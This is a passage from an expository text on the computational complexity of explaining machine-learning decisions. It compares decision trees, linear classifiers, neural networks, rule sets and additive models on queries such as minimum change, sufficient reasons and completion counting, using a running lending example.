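The queries that separate linear classifiers from decision trees correspond fairly well to the two kinds of simplicity that Räz described. In a linear classifier, a change in a feature has the same effect everywhere, so it is easy to pick the most useful features. A tree divides the possible applicants into regions, so it is easy to add up how many fall under each decision. This comparison doesn't support a general claim that either model is more interpretable.

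In *Even-if Explanations* (2024), other researchers found the same division for another query, the maximum number of answers that could change without altering the decision. The applicant who scores 10 would still get the loan with three answers reversed, losing c and e but gaining d, for a score of 8. Like the minimum-change query, this one is in P for diagrams and linear classifiers and NP-complete for networks.

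Every proof in the networks column begins by writing a formula or circuit as a network, so the results favoring decision trees and linear classifiers over networks are not independent evidence.

### Counting with small weights, or approximately

Linear classifiers and networks no longer tie on completion counts if the weights are small. The lender's weights add up to 11, so an applicant gets the loan exactly when the features they lack weigh at most 5 in total. The table below counts the possible sets of missing features. Each row allows one more feature to be missing, and each column limits the total weight of the missing features.

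| Features that may be missing | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| d, e | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| c, d, e | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| b, c, d, e | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| a, b, c, d, e | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 16 |

Each entry is the sum of two entries in the row above. The one directly above covers applicants who have the new feature, and the one further left by the new feature's weight covers applicants who lack it. When b, with weight 3, is added, the entry under 5 becomes 8 + 5 = 13. This is the completion count when only a is fixed as "yes", and it matches the count from the tree. The last entry, 16, is the total number of applicants the lender approves.

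The number of columns in the table grows with the values of the weights. A rule with 50 features and whole-number weights below 100 needs fewer than 250,000 entries, which a computer can fill in quickly. If the weights have sixty binary digits, the table may need a billion billion columns. Barceló and colleagues account for this by assuming that the weights are written in unary, where the number 6 takes six strokes. The model's written size then grows with the values of its weights, and filling in the table takes time polynomial in that size. Decimal weights are first multiplied by a common factor to make them whole numbers, so three decimal places make the table a thousand times wider.

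Counting completions for neural networks remains #P-complete even when every weight is written in unary, because the units that imitate logical gates need only small weights and biases.

Linear classifiers also have an advantage when an approximate count is enough. *A Deterministic Polynomial-time Approximation Scheme for Counting Knapsack Solutions* (2010) and *Polynomial-Time Approximation Schemes for Knapsack and Related Counting Problems using Branching Programs* (2010) independently gave algorithms that count knapsack solutions to within any chosen relative error ε, without using random numbers, in time polynomial in n and 1/ε. Jin, Park and Saha (2026) explain in *Faster Deterministic Approximation for Counting Knapsack* that the main idea is to compress the counts. The entries along each row of the table above never fall and never exceed 2ⁿ, so the algorithm only needs to record the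 points where the count has grown by a further factor of 1 + ε. With 50 features and an error of 1%, there are about 3,500 such points, however large the weights. Errors accumulate as the algorithm combines features, so the points must be somewhat closer together, but the running time stays polynomial.

Researchers are still making these algorithms faster. Jin and colleagues reduced the deterministic running time from roughly n^2.5 to n^2.4 for a fixed error. Feng and Jin had already reached roughly n^1.5 with a randomized algorithm in *Approximately Counting Knapsack Solutions in Subquadratic Time* (2024).

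The reduction to knapsack has to count what an applicant lacks, as the table does. If we instead approximated the number of refusals and subtracted it from 2ⁿ, the estimate of approvals could be very inaccurate when approvals are rare, because a 1% error in the refusals might exceed the total number of approvals.

For networks, no polynomial-time algorithm, even a randomised one, can guarantee a small relative error unless NP equals RP. RP is the class of yes/no problems that a fast randomised algorithm can solve without ever wrongly answering "yes" and with only a limited chance of wrongly answering "no". An estimate with a small relative error would distinguish zero approvals from at least one, which would solve satisfiability.

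This limit matters only when approvals are rare. Running a network on 10,000 random completions usually gives the share it approves to within one percentage point. That is accurate enough to distinguish a share of 13/16 from 5/8, but not one approval in a billion from none.

### When the changes are few or the reason is short

NP-completeness treats the k in "at most k changes" like any other part of the input. In practice k is often small, since a refused applicant has little use for advice to change thirty things. Parameterized complexity, a branch of complexity theory, separates such a number, the parameter, from the size n of the rest of the input. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, use it to study explanation queries in detail. The main classes are these:

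- A problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) if some algorithm solves it in f(k) · nᶜ steps, where f may grow very fast but the exponent c does not depend on k.
- XP contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in n^f(k) steps. The time is polynomial for each fixed k, but the exponent may grow with k.
- The W-hierarchy, with levels W[1], W[2] and so on, lies between FPT and XP. Theorists believe that problems hard for any of its levels are not fixed-parameter tractable.
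- Para-NP contains the problems that are in NP for every fixed k. Problems hard for this class are NP-hard even at some constant value of k, so keeping k small does not make them tractable.

The museum's problem is fixed-parameter tractable. One can pick a corridor without a guard and try placing a guard at each of its two ends in turn. Repeating this for k guards gives at most 2ᵏ combinations, or 1,024 for ten guards. Finding k people in a crowd who all know one another is in XP, because one can try every group of k, but it is W[1]-complete. For ten people in a crowd of a thousand, there are more than 10²³ groups.

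The levels of the W-hierarchy are based on the problem of deciding whether a logical circuit can output "yes" with exactly k inputs switched on. Level t allows circuits of bounded depth in which no path from an input to the output passes through more than t large gates (those with more than two inputs). The problem closely resembles the minimum change query for an applicant whose answers are all "no".

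Ordyniak and colleagues point out that minimum change is in XP for every family whose models run in polynomial time, including networks, because a computer can try every set of up to k changes. With 40 features and at most three changes, this requires running the model on 10,701 applications, which is easy even for a large network. With 1,000 features and at most five changes, it requires more than eight trillion runs. So although the query is NP-complete for networks, many of the applicants most likely to ask it could get an answer.

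Minimum sufficient reasons are harder to find for networks than for decision trees. With k as the parameter, finding a reason of at most k features in a single tree is W[1]-hard, but it is in XP because one can check each set of k features quickly. The problem is fixed-parameter tractable if the parameter is instead the number of approving leaves or of refusing leaves, whichever is smaller. For networks, the problem is already hard at k = 0. A reason with no features exists only if the network gives everyone the same decision, and the proof for checking sufficient reasons shows that deciding this is coNP-hard. Networks are therefore harder than trees even when the reasons are short. A person can search a tree of moderate size for a short reason by brute force, but even verifying one candidate may be infeasible for a network.

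### Shallow and deep networks

People also tend to regard shallow networks as more interpretable than deep ones. The ordinary complexity classes cannot be used to test this, because Barceló and colleagues' hardness results already hold for networks with a small, fixed number of layers. For a finer comparison, they analyzed the minimum change query using parameterized complexity, with the number of changes as the parameter.

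They consider restricted networks, in which the number of digits in each weight grows at most with the logarithm of the number of units. They also use a variant of the W-hierarchy built from majority gates, which output "yes" if more than half of their inputs are "yes". Two ReLUs are enough to imitate such a gate. If x of its n inputs are "yes", and m is n/2 rounded down, then

max(0, x − m) − max(0, x − m − 1)

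equals 1 when x is greater than m and 0 otherwise.

Their theorem gives lower and upper bounds on the query's difficulty for networks with 3t + 3 layers, counting the output layer. For every t ≥ 1, the query is hard for level t of the majority hierarchy and belongs to level 3t + 7.

The lower bound comes from fitting level-t circuits into 3t + 3 layers. A path through such a circuit meets at most t large gates, with at most t + 1 stretches of small gates before, between and after them. Each stretch has a bounded number of inputs, so two layers of large gates, forming an "or" of several "ands", can replace it. That makes t + 2(t + 1) layers, and the construction adds one more at the output.

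The upper bound comes from translating a network back into a majority circuit. Because the weights are restricted, each ReLU's output, after rescaling, is a whole number of limited size. A row of yes/no units can represent it, with one unit for each value it might reach. Turning these units into majority gates and encoding the applicant's present answers adds four layers.

| Layers in the network | Hard for level | Belongs to level |
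|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 10 |
| 12 | 3 | 16 |
| 36 | 11 | 40 |

If every level of the majority hierarchy is strictly larger than the one below, then networks with 6 layers are strictly more c-interpretable than networks with 36. This is because level 10 contains the query for the shallower networks, and the query for the deeper ones is hard for level 11. In general, by the theorem, networks with 3t + 3 layers are strictly more c-interpretable than networks with 9t + 27 layers under the same assumption.

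The query is at least as hard for 12-layer networks as for 6-layer ones, because adding layers that only pass values along turns a 6-layer network into an equivalent 12-layer one. Whether it is harder remains open. The 12-layer query is hard for level 3, but the 6-layer query could lie anywhere from level 1 to level 10. The smallest depth that these bounds separate from 6 layers is 36. The ranking also covers only how the work grows with the number of features changed. For an applicant with 40 features who will change at most three, brute-force search runs the network 10,701 times at either depth.

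*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) links depth more closely to the ordinary W-hierarchy. The result is for ReLU networks with real-valued inputs, and the parameter is the number of inputs. For every ℓ ≥ 2, deciding whether an ℓ-layer network ever gives a positive output is W[ℓ − 1]-hard, so each extra layer raises the lower bound by one level. Without matching upper bounds, this still does not show that the problem gets strictly harder with each layer.

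Froese and colleagues do find a gap between neighbouring depths on a different question, which is whether a network always gives different outputs for different inputs. Deciding this is fixed-parameter tractable for two layers. For three layers, it is hard for coW[1], the class of problems whose complements are in W[1], so theorists would not expect it to be fixed-parameter tractable. The result shows that a single extra layer can matter, though the question is about the whole network and does not explain any one prediction.

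A neural network's width may matter more than its depth in determining how hard some explanations are to compute. SHAP is a widely used method that divides the credit for a prediction among the features. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) shows that computing SHAP is hard for binarized networks, whose weights and internal signals take only two values, even when their depth is constant. It becomes tractable when both the width and the sparsity of the connections are fixed.

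## How the comparison depends on the question asked

The four queries that Barceló and colleagues compared each concern a single applicant, and any combination of answers counts as a possible applicant. A sufficient reason must guarantee the decision. Researchers have since relaxed each of these conditions. The queries are never easier to answer for neural networks than for the simpler models, but they are sometimes no harder, and linear classifiers lose their advantage more often than decision trees do.

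### From one applicant to every applicant

An auditor may want to know which features a lender's model uses at all, rather than why it refused one person. Bassan and colleagues define a global sufficient reason as a set of features that is a sufficient reason for every possible applicant, so any two applicants who match on those features get the same decision.

For an applicant who has all five features, a and b are enough to guarantee approval. Across all applicants, however, the lender's rule depends on all five. Someone with only a, d and e scores exactly 6 and would be refused if any one of those features were missing. The same is true of someone with only b, c and d.

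A single applicant can have many minimal sufficient reasons. The applicant with all five features has five such reasons: a and b; a and c; a, d and e; b, c and d; and b, c and e. As a worst case, Bassan and colleagues use a rule that approves anyone with at least half of n features. For an applicant with all n features, every set of half the features is a minimal sufficient reason. With 40 features, there are about 138 billion such sets.

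There is only one minimal global sufficient reason, and it consists of every feature that is decisive for at least one applicant. A feature is decisive for an applicant if changing that answer alone would reverse the decision. Every global sufficient reason must include all of these features, since otherwise two applicants could agree on every feature in the reason and get different decisions. These features are also sufficient by themselves. If two applicants agree on all of them, one can be turned into the other by changing one answer at a time, and the decision never changes because none of the changed features is decisive for anybody.

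The minimal global reason is therefore the list of features that can change the model's output. Dropping features one at a time, in any order, finds this list, which is also the smallest global reason.

Bassan and colleagues worked out the complexity of five global queries:

| Query about all applicants | Decision trees | Linear classifiers | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set a global sufficient reason? | P | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
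| Is there a global sufficient reason with at most k features? | P | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Is this feature never decisive? | P | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Is this feature decisive for everyone? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| How often do two applicants who agree on this set get the same decision? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

For one applicant, a minimum sufficient reason is easier to find for linear classifiers than for trees. In the second row, the query is easier for trees, and it is as hard for linear classifiers as for networks. It is also easier for networks than it was for one applicant (coNP-complete instead of Σ₂ᵖ-complete), because there is no longer a huge number of candidate sets to search. Bassan and colleagues point out that n calls to a neural network verifier, a program that checks whether a network can violate a stated property, would be enough to find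 the answer.

One can check whether a set of features is a global reason for a tree by comparing the path to each approving leaf with the path to each refusing leaf. If any two such paths never give different answers about a feature in the set, then two applicants can match on the whole set but get different decisions, so the set is not a global reason. The lender's tree has five leaves of each kind, so this takes 25 comparisons.

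Bassan and colleagues state their results for decision diagrams in general, but their comparison of leaves relies on each leaf having a single path, which is true only of trees. A polynomial algorithm for all free diagrams would settle a problem that Darwiche and Marquis listed as open, whether one can test in polynomial time that two free diagrams always agree. This is because one can join any two diagrams under a first test on a new feature, and that feature is never decisive exactly when the two diagrams agree on every input.

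Linear classifiers become hard because a feature's weight doesn't show whether the feature ever matters. In the lender's rule, e has a weight of 1 and the threshold is 6, so e is decisive only for applicants whose other features total exactly 5. There are such applicants, for example those with only a and d. Now consider the rule

4a + 4b + 2c + 2d + e ≥ 6.

The first four weights are even, so no combination of them totals 5, and e never affects a decision even though its weight is positive. In general, checking whether some of the weights add up to a given total is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. Bassan and colleagues turn any subset-sum problem into a linear classifier by adding one feature with a weight of ½ and setting the threshold ¼ above the target. The extra feature can affect a decision only if some of the original numbers add up to exactly the target.

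As with completion counts, checking whether a feature is ever decisive is hard for linear classifiers only when the weights are large. If the weights are small whole numbers, it can be done quickly with a table of reachable totals. The problem is then again easier for linear classifiers than for networks, where it is hard even with small weights.

Bassan and colleagues take the result as support for a view they attribute to Christoph Molnar, that a linear model's weights explain its individual decisions better than its overall behaviour. This seems to conflict with Räz's account, in which people can infer a linear model's overall behaviour from its behaviour in one region, but both can be right because they concern different outputs, the score and the decision. In the rule above, the formula makes it obvious that having e always adds 1 to the score, but not whether that point ever changes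 a decision.

The fourth row of the table shows the opposite pattern. Checking whether a feature is decisive for one applicant is easy for all three families, since one can change the applicant's answer for that feature and run the model again. Checking whether it is decisive for everyone is hard for networks but easy for the other two. The proof takes any logical formula and builds a network that approves an applicant exactly when the formula is true and the applicant also has one new feature. The new feature is decisive for everyone if and only if the formula is always true.

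For the last row, Bassan and colleagues show that the global count can be used to work out how many applicants a linear classifier approves. If it approves m applicants and refuses t, then m² + t² ordered pairs get the same decision. Since m + t is known, this determines the two numbers, but not which is which. Adding a feature with a very large weight resolves this by making one particular decision at least as common as the other.

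Another kind of global explanation is what some researchers call an absolute explanation, a partial application that guarantees a particular decision. For example, answering yes to a and b might guarantee approval. Checking an absolute explanation is much like checking a sufficient reason, so it is easy for linear classifiers and coNP-complete for networks. Linear classifiers therefore keep their advantage when the question is whether a given rule of thumb is reliable, but lose it when the question is which features affect anyone's decision.

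### Reasons that hold most of the time

The minimal global reason is often uninformative because most features are decisive for at least one applicant. Sufficient reasons for a single applicant can also be long if they must rule out every exception. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) therefore studies reasons that need only hold with some probability δ. A set of features is δ-sufficient for an applicant if the decision stays the same with probability at least δ when we fix the applicant's answers to those features and draw the rest from some distribution.

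Suppose the lender's five features are independent and each is present with probability 1/2. An applicant who has feature a is then approved with probability 13/16, or about 81%. Having a is therefore an 80%-sufficient reason for approval on its own, while a reason that guarantees approval needs at least two features.

The relaxation shortens explanations but makes them harder to find, because fixing another answer can lower the probability. Suppose an approved applicant has a but not c. Fixing only the answer on a gives a 13/16 chance of approval, and fixing both answers lowers it to 5/8. At δ = 0.8, the answer on a is therefore sufficient by itself, but the two answers together are not. This cannot happen when a reason must guarantee the decision, because fixing more answers never removes a guarantee.

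This breaks the procedure of dropping one feature at a time. Imagine a small decision tree that always approves applicants who have neither p nor q. It approves those with exactly one of the two if they also have r, and those with both if they have r or s. Suppose an applicant has all four features and δ is 0.65:

| Answers fixed | Chance of approval |
|---|---|
| p and q | 0.75 |
| p only | 0.625 |
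| q only | 0.625 |
| none | 0.6875 |

The procedure can drop r and s but then stops at p and q, because dropping either one alone takes the probability below 0.65. Fixing no features would have been enough, so to be sure that a set is minimal, one may have to check many of its subsets, not only those with one feature fewer.

Marcelo Arenas and co-authors showed in 2022 that this difficulty is unavoidable. As Bassan and colleagues report, finding even a subset-minimal probabilistic reason for one applicant is NP-hard for decision trees, including when all features are independent fair coin tosses. Finding a subset-minimal reason that guarantees the decision takes only polynomial time. So trees lose one of the things that made them easy to explain when a reason only has to make the decision highly probable.

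Bassan and colleagues find that the global version has better properties. They average the probability over all applicants, which amounts to drawing two applicants at random who agree on a set of features and checking how often they get the same decision. The set is globally δ-sufficient if the decisions match with probability at least δ.

Adding a feature to the set never lowers this average. If a share p of the applicants with the same values for every feature in the set are approved, two random members of that group get the same decision with probability p² + (1 − p)². Adding a feature splits the group in two, and since this function curves upwards, its average over the two parts, weighted by size, is at least its value for the whole group.

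In the lender's rule, with no features fixed, half of all applicants are approved and the probability of agreement is 0.5. Splitting applicants by c gives two groups, with approval rates of 11/16 and 5/16, and the probability of agreement rises to 0.57 in both. Knowing c therefore makes decisions more predictable on average, although it makes the decision less predictable for an approved applicant whose answer to c is "no".

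A greedy algorithm therefore works. It starts with all the features and repeatedly drops the one whose removal lowers the probability least, stopping when any further removal would take the probability below δ. For the lender's rule with δ = 0.9, it can drop e, leaving a probability of 0.94, and then d, leaving 0.91. Dropping a, b or c as well would lower the probability to 0.77 or less. An auditor would learn that a, b and c settle most decisions, which is more useful than learning that each of the five features affects at least one decision.

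The minimal set is no longer unique when δ is less than 1. With δ = 0.75, {a, b} and {a, c} are both minimal sets for the lender's rule. Bassan and colleagues show that there can be exponentially many minimal sets. This isn't a problem for the greedy algorithm, which only has to find one of them, but two auditors could correctly report different sets.

The algorithm runs in polynomial time whenever the probability of agreement is easy to compute. It is easy to compute for decision trees if the features are independent, and for every model that runs in polynomial time, including neural networks, if the distribution is a fixed dataset. With a fixed dataset, one can run the model once on each record, group the records by their answers, and count how often members of the same group get the same decision.

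Trees, linear classifiers and networks therefore tie on this query. The network's internal structure is irrelevant because the algorithm uses only its decisions on the records. This is also a weakness of the query as a measure of interpretability, because the algorithm can drop a feature that matters only to applicants unlike anyone in the dataset, whereas a tree or a verifier could reveal that feature's effect. The result shows that some questions about a network are easy to answer if the answers don't have to be guaranteed for unseen cases.

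Questions about one applicant are still hard to answer when the dataset is fixed. Bassan and colleagues prove that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds a subset-minimal probabilistic reason for neural networks or for tree ensembles, which combine the outputs of many trees.

To look for the fewest features, Bassan and colleagues use an algorithm that starts with none and adds the most useful one at each step. Such algorithms can miss features that are useful only in combination. In the lender's rule, adding c first raises the probability of agreement by 0.07, but adding it after a and b raises the probability by 0.14. Bassan and colleagues still prove that, for a fixed dataset and independent features, the global set the algorithm finds is at most a bounded factor larger than the smallest possible. For one applicant, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a bounded factor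 unless P equals NP, even if the dataset has a single record.

### Leaving out impossible applicants

A sufficient reason must guarantee the model's output whatever values the other features take, including combinations that no applicant could have. Suppose that d records whether an applicant's debts are below 20% of income, and e whether they are below 40%, so everyone with d also has e. For an applicant with a, d and e, the shortest sufficient reason uses all three features, because without e the score would fall to 5. If impossible combinations are excluded, a and d are enough.

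*Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) adds a second model to each query to decide which inputs are realistic. An explanation then has to hold only for the inputs that the second model accepts. Minimum change, for example, becomes the smallest number of changes that produces a realistic applicant who receives the other decision.

A filter can be much more complicated than the model it serves. Their main example is a decision tree that tells images of the digit 0 from images of the digit 1. Most combinations of pixels are not images of digits at all, and recognising those that are may take a deep neural network. The effect on the original queries is large:

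| Query | Tree, no filter | Tree, network as filter | Linear classifier, no filter | Linear classifier, network as filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | P | NP-complete | P | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Completion count | P | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |

In every row, the filtered query is exactly as hard as the same query about a neural network. Amir and colleagues prove this by building a network into the filter. Given any network and an applicant x, they construct a tree or linear classifier that approves only x, and a filter that accepts exactly those applicants to whom the network gives a different decision from x. The realistic applicants who get a different decision from x under the simple model are then exactly those whom the network treats differently from x, so explaining the simple model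 means explaining the network.

The filter in this construction rejects x, the person who wants the explanation, but the proof would also work if the filter accepted x, because x cannot get a different decision from itself. A more serious objection to the construction is that real filters need not be so complicated. The rule about debts needs a tree with only two tests, and records with a few dozen yes/no features may require little more than a list of such rules.

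Trees remain as easy to explain as before when the filter is also a decision tree. Attaching a copy of the filter to every leaf of the lender's tree, and removing tests whose answers are already known, gives a single tree whose size is at most about the product of the two trees' sizes. Amir and colleagues claim the same for decision diagrams, but this cannot hold for all free diagrams unless P equals NP. With diagrams as both model and filter, one could use the minimum change query to test whether one diagram approves everyone another approves. Darwiche and Marquis had shown that free diagrams do not support that test.

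Amir and colleagues prove that minimum change becomes NP-complete for linear classifiers even when the filter is linear. The model can require a total to be at least T and the filter can require it to be at most T, so together they require some of the weights to add up to exactly T. This is a version of the subset-sum problem, which also made the global queries hard. Linear classifiers are easy to explain when one only has to push the score as far as possible in one direction, but hard when the score has to land in a narrow range.

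A filter that is a small tree is less of a problem for a linear classifier. To find the minimum change, one can take each accepting leaf of the filter, make the changes that its path requires, and then reverse the remaining answers in order of importance. Finding a minimum sufficient reason does become NP-hard, however. It is at least as hard for a linear classifier with a tree filter as for a tree alone, by the same construction that hides a network in a filter.

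Amir and colleagues conclude that the complexity of an explanation depends on the input distribution as well as the model and the query. This weakens any argument that a bank's decision tree is easy to explain because the tree is simple. If the bank needs a neural network to distinguish realistic applicants from unrealistic ones, the tree's explanations depend on that network too.

### From single queries to query languages

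A critic could object that researchers can choose the ranking by choosing the query. Finding a minimum reason for one applicant is computationally easier for linear classifiers than for trees, but finding a global one is harder. On a fixed dataset, linear classifiers, trees and networks rank equally. Amir and colleagues accept that interpretability is subjective and that there may be no single correct way to analyse it. They respond by proving theorems about many queries at once. The construction with the filter works for any query that depends only on which inputs get a different decision from x, and they think this shared structure could lead to more general assessments.

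A more systematic reply is to compare models on every question that a formal language can express. Arenas and co-authors introduced such a language in 2021, called FOIL, for first-order interpretability logic. Its statements are about partial applications, and use "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists". It has only two basic relations. Pos(y) means that y is a complete application that the model approves, and x ⊆ y means that y contains all the answers in x and possibly more. For example, the formula

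∀y ((x ⊆ y and y is complete) → Pos(y))

means that the model approves every completion of x. Completeness needs no extra relation, because an application is complete if no other application adds answers to it. FOIL can also express that a partial application is a sufficient reason, and that none of its answers can be dropped.

*EXPLAINER* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) proves that FOIL is too weak in one respect and too strong in another. It is too weak to express that a sufficient reason has the fewest possible features, even when the model is a decision tree. The proof uses a tree that approves applicants who have all the features in one group or all the features in another. For an applicant who has every feature, each group is a minimal sufficient reason. If the groups are the same size, both reasons have the fewest possible features, but if the second group has one more feature,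 only the first does. FOIL can express that one set of answers contains another but cannot directly compare their sizes, and any fixed formula gives the same result in both cases once the groups are large enough.

FOIL is too strong because its formulas can alternate "for all" and "there exists" any number of times. For every level of the polynomial hierarchy, Arenas and colleagues give a fixed FOIL formula for which evaluation on decision trees is hard for that level. Trees therefore have no advantage that covers the whole language. The hardest of the four original queries was NP-complete for trees, but this partly reflects which queries Barceló and colleagues chose.

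Trees translate quickly into networks, so networks never rank above trees in interpretability on a FOIL query. The size of the gap, if any, depends on the query.

Arenas and colleagues propose a replacement, also called EXPLAINER. It adds a relation that compares how many answers two partial applications contain. Formulas can refer to the model only by testing whether it approves every completion of a partial application or whether it refuses every completion. Formulas that use these tests can have only limited alternation, but one can combine them with "and", "or" and "not". This is enough to express minimum change, minimum sufficient reasons, and whether a feature belongs to some minimal reason or to all of them.

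Their main theorem covers every family of models for which the two tests can be done in polynomial time. For such a family, answering a given EXPLAINER query takes at most a fixed number of calls to a solver for NP problems, however large the model. A related language, OPT-FOIL, finds an explanation instead of checking one, and takes a polynomial number of calls. Although satisfiability is NP-complete, SAT solvers can often handle such calls in practice. Arenas and colleagues note that researchers already use these solvers to explain tree-based models of moderate size.

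The two tests are nearly the same as checking a sufficient reason, so decision trees and linear classifiers meet this condition. Neural networks do not, unless P equals NP. The theorem's bound also cannot hold for networks unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, since finding a minimum sufficient reason for a network is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. One condition therefore separates trees and linear classifiers from networks, as the popular claim does, and it applies to a whole language of queries. This is better evidence for the claim than a few separate results, because nobody had to pick the individual queries.

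The result still depends on the choice of query language. Arenas and colleagues limited quantifier alternation to keep queries within reach of SAT solvers. FOIL has no such limit, and for every level of the polynomial hierarchy, some FOIL query is hard for that level even on decision trees. EXPLAINER's list of explanations also omits completion counting, the original query on which linear classifiers tie with neural networks. It omits probabilistic reasons as well, which are hard to find even for trees.

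A query language makes the choice of questions easier to examine than a list of queries does. Anyone who thinks that counting matters can point out that the language lacks it and propose an extension, and a theorem about the extended language would show how much harder the addition makes queries to answer. Arenas and colleagues say that no single kind of explanation is best for all users, models or applications, and they offer a language partly so that users can combine several. They do not claim that logic can settle which questions are worth asking.

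## Rule lists, additive models and ensembles built from simple parts

Many models that people call readable are built from small parts. A rule list is a series of short if-then rules, an additive model adds up one curve per feature, and an ensemble takes a vote among several models. A person can read each part separately, so one might expect questions about the whole model to take little computation to answer too. These families test the complexity-based definition harder than the original three did, because its ranking of them could easily differ from the way people usually rank them.

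### Rule sets

A rule set approves anyone who meets all the conditions of at least one rule, and refuses everyone else. Five rules express the lender's policy:

- a and b
- a and c
- a, d and e
- b, c and d
- b, c and e

Many people would find this easier to read than the ten-leaf tree. When a rule set approves an applicant, the empty set of features is a sufficient reason for the approval exactly when the model approves everybody, as with networks. Here that means the rules together cover every possible applicant. Any logical formula that consists of alternatives can be turned into a rule set by making each alternative a rule. The rules then cover everyone exactly when the formula is true under every assignment, and deciding that is coNP-complete. Ordyniak and colleagues point out that this holds even if no rule has more than three conditions. Checking a sufficient reason is therefore coNP-complete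 for rule sets, as it is for neural networks.

Rule sets are also as hard as networks on the other three queries. Counting completions is #P-complete, because a rule set refuses an applicant only when every rule fails, so counting the refused applicants means counting the solutions to a satisfiability problem. Minimum change is NP-complete. Minimum sufficient reason was harder to classify, because the construction that Barceló and colleagues used for networks produces a formula that is no longer a list of alternatives. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) found a gap in an earlier proof for such formulas and used a different proof to show that the query is Σ₂ᵖ-hard.

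The tie is surprising because rule sets express much less than networks do. A network needs only a few dozen units to approve exactly the applicants who have an odd number of 20 features, but a rule set needs 524,288 rules, because any rule that leaves out a feature would also cover applicants with an even number. So networks rank last on every query because they can simulate circuits, but that doesn't explain why rule sets tie with them.

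The rules are hard to reason about together because they overlap. The five approving leaves of the lender's tree also give five rules, but these contain 19 conditions instead of 13, because each one also lists the answers that keep an applicant out of the other leaves. No applicant meets two of these longer rules, so adding the number of applicants each one covers gives the total approvals, 8 + 4 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 16. The shorter rules are easier to read, but their counts add up to 8 + 8 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 28 because many applicants meet more than one rule.

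The difficulty also depends on whether the decision is an approval or a refusal. A set of answers guarantees refusal exactly when it contradicts a condition in every rule, which is easy to check. The smallest change that would get a refused applicant approved is also easy to find, by counting the conditions the applicant fails in each rule and taking the lowest count. For an approved applicant, the rule they met is already a sufficient reason, but checking whether a different or shorter reason is sufficient may be hard. To reverse an approval, the changes must break every rule the applicant meets without satisfying another. Someone with all five features has to lose at least one feature from each of the lender's rules, and losing a and b is enough. The museum's guarding problem has the same form. Each corridor becomes a rule with two conditions, one for each end, and the features the applicant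 must lose are the junctions that need guards.

### What makes rule sets tractable again

Keeping the rules short does not help by itself, since three conditions per rule are enough for hardness. Having few rules does help. To count the applicants whom the lender's five rules cover, one can start from the total of 28, subtract the applicants who meet each pair of rules, add back those who meet each group of three, and so on:

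28 − 20 + 12 − 5 + 1 = 16.

Each number in the sum is easy to compute, because meeting several rules at once means meeting all their conditions. But the number of combinations grows from 31 with five rules to about 10¹⁵ with 50. Restricting the same sum to the completions of a partial application shows whether a reason is sufficient.

Ordyniak and colleagues prove more generally that finding the smallest sufficient reason and finding the smallest change are both fixed-parameter tractable when the parameter is the number of rules. They translate the rules into a logical circuit that becomes a set of trees when a few gates per rule are removed, and then apply a general theorem about such circuits. The proof does not provide a practical algorithm, because its bound on the circuit's complexity is 3 · 2³ᵐ for m rules, or 98,304 for five rules, and the running time grows very fast with that number.

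Short rules make a minimum change easier to find if the number of changes is also small. The algorithm picks a rule that still prevents the target outcome and tries breaking each of its conditions. With at most three conditions per rule and at most four changes, it tries at most 3⁴ = 81 sequences for each target outcome. Without a limit on rule length, the query is W[2]-hard in the number of changes, so theorists do not expect an algorithm of this kind to exist. For sufficient reasons, limiting both the rule length and the size of the reason does not help, because even the empty reason is hard to check.

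Ordyniak and colleagues consider the contrast with decision trees perhaps their most striking result. They suggest that how a model organises its decisions can matter more for explanation than how simple its rules appear.

### Adding an order

A rule list tries its rules in order and follows the first one that applies. Any rule set can be rewritten as a rule list without lengthening a rule, so lists are at least as hard to explain. They also lose the advantage that an approved applicant's rule is a sufficient reason. Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, gives a list with six features and seven rules, of which the first four, restated as lending rules, are:

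1. If p and r, approve.
2. Otherwise, if q, s and u, refuse.
3. Otherwise, if r but not p, approve.
4. Otherwise, if s and u, refuse.

Rule 2 refuses an applicant who has only q, s and u. Those three answers don't guarantee the refusal, because rule 1 would approve someone who also had p and r. The reason must therefore include the applicant's "no" to p or to r. If it includes the "no" to r, it doesn't need the answer to q, because rule 4 would refuse the applicant anyway. Marques-Silva's conclusion that q is irrelevant holds only for this choice. If the reason includes the "no" to p instead, it needs q, because without q rule 3 could approve someone who had r. The refusal therefore has two minimal reasons, and neither matches rule 2.

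These hardness results concern the worst case. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2021) proves that explaining rule lists is computationally hard and encodes the task as a satisfiability problem. In experiments on rule lists like those used in practice, solvers found explanations very efficiently and could usually list all of them.

### Additive models

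An additive model computes a total of the form

β₀ + β₁f₁(x₁) + β₂f₂(x₂) + … + βₙfₙ(xₙ),

where each component fᵢ depends on only one feature. In regression, the model's output is the total itself. In classification, the model answers yes if the total is at least zero. The components may be splines, which are curves made of polynomial pieces, or they may be neural networks or boosted trees, whose outputs are added together. Practitioners value these models for their interpretability because they can examine the effect of each feature separately.

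If every feature is yes/no, an additive model is just a linear classifier, even if its components are neural networks. A component that can only take two values contributes no more than a weight. The two families differ when features have more values, as in this scoring rule, which requires at least 7 points for approval:

| Feature | Possible points | This applicant | Most the score can fall |
|---|---|---|---|
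| Income | low 0, middle 3, high 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Age | under 25: 0, 25 to 60: 4, over 60: 2 | 4 | 4 |
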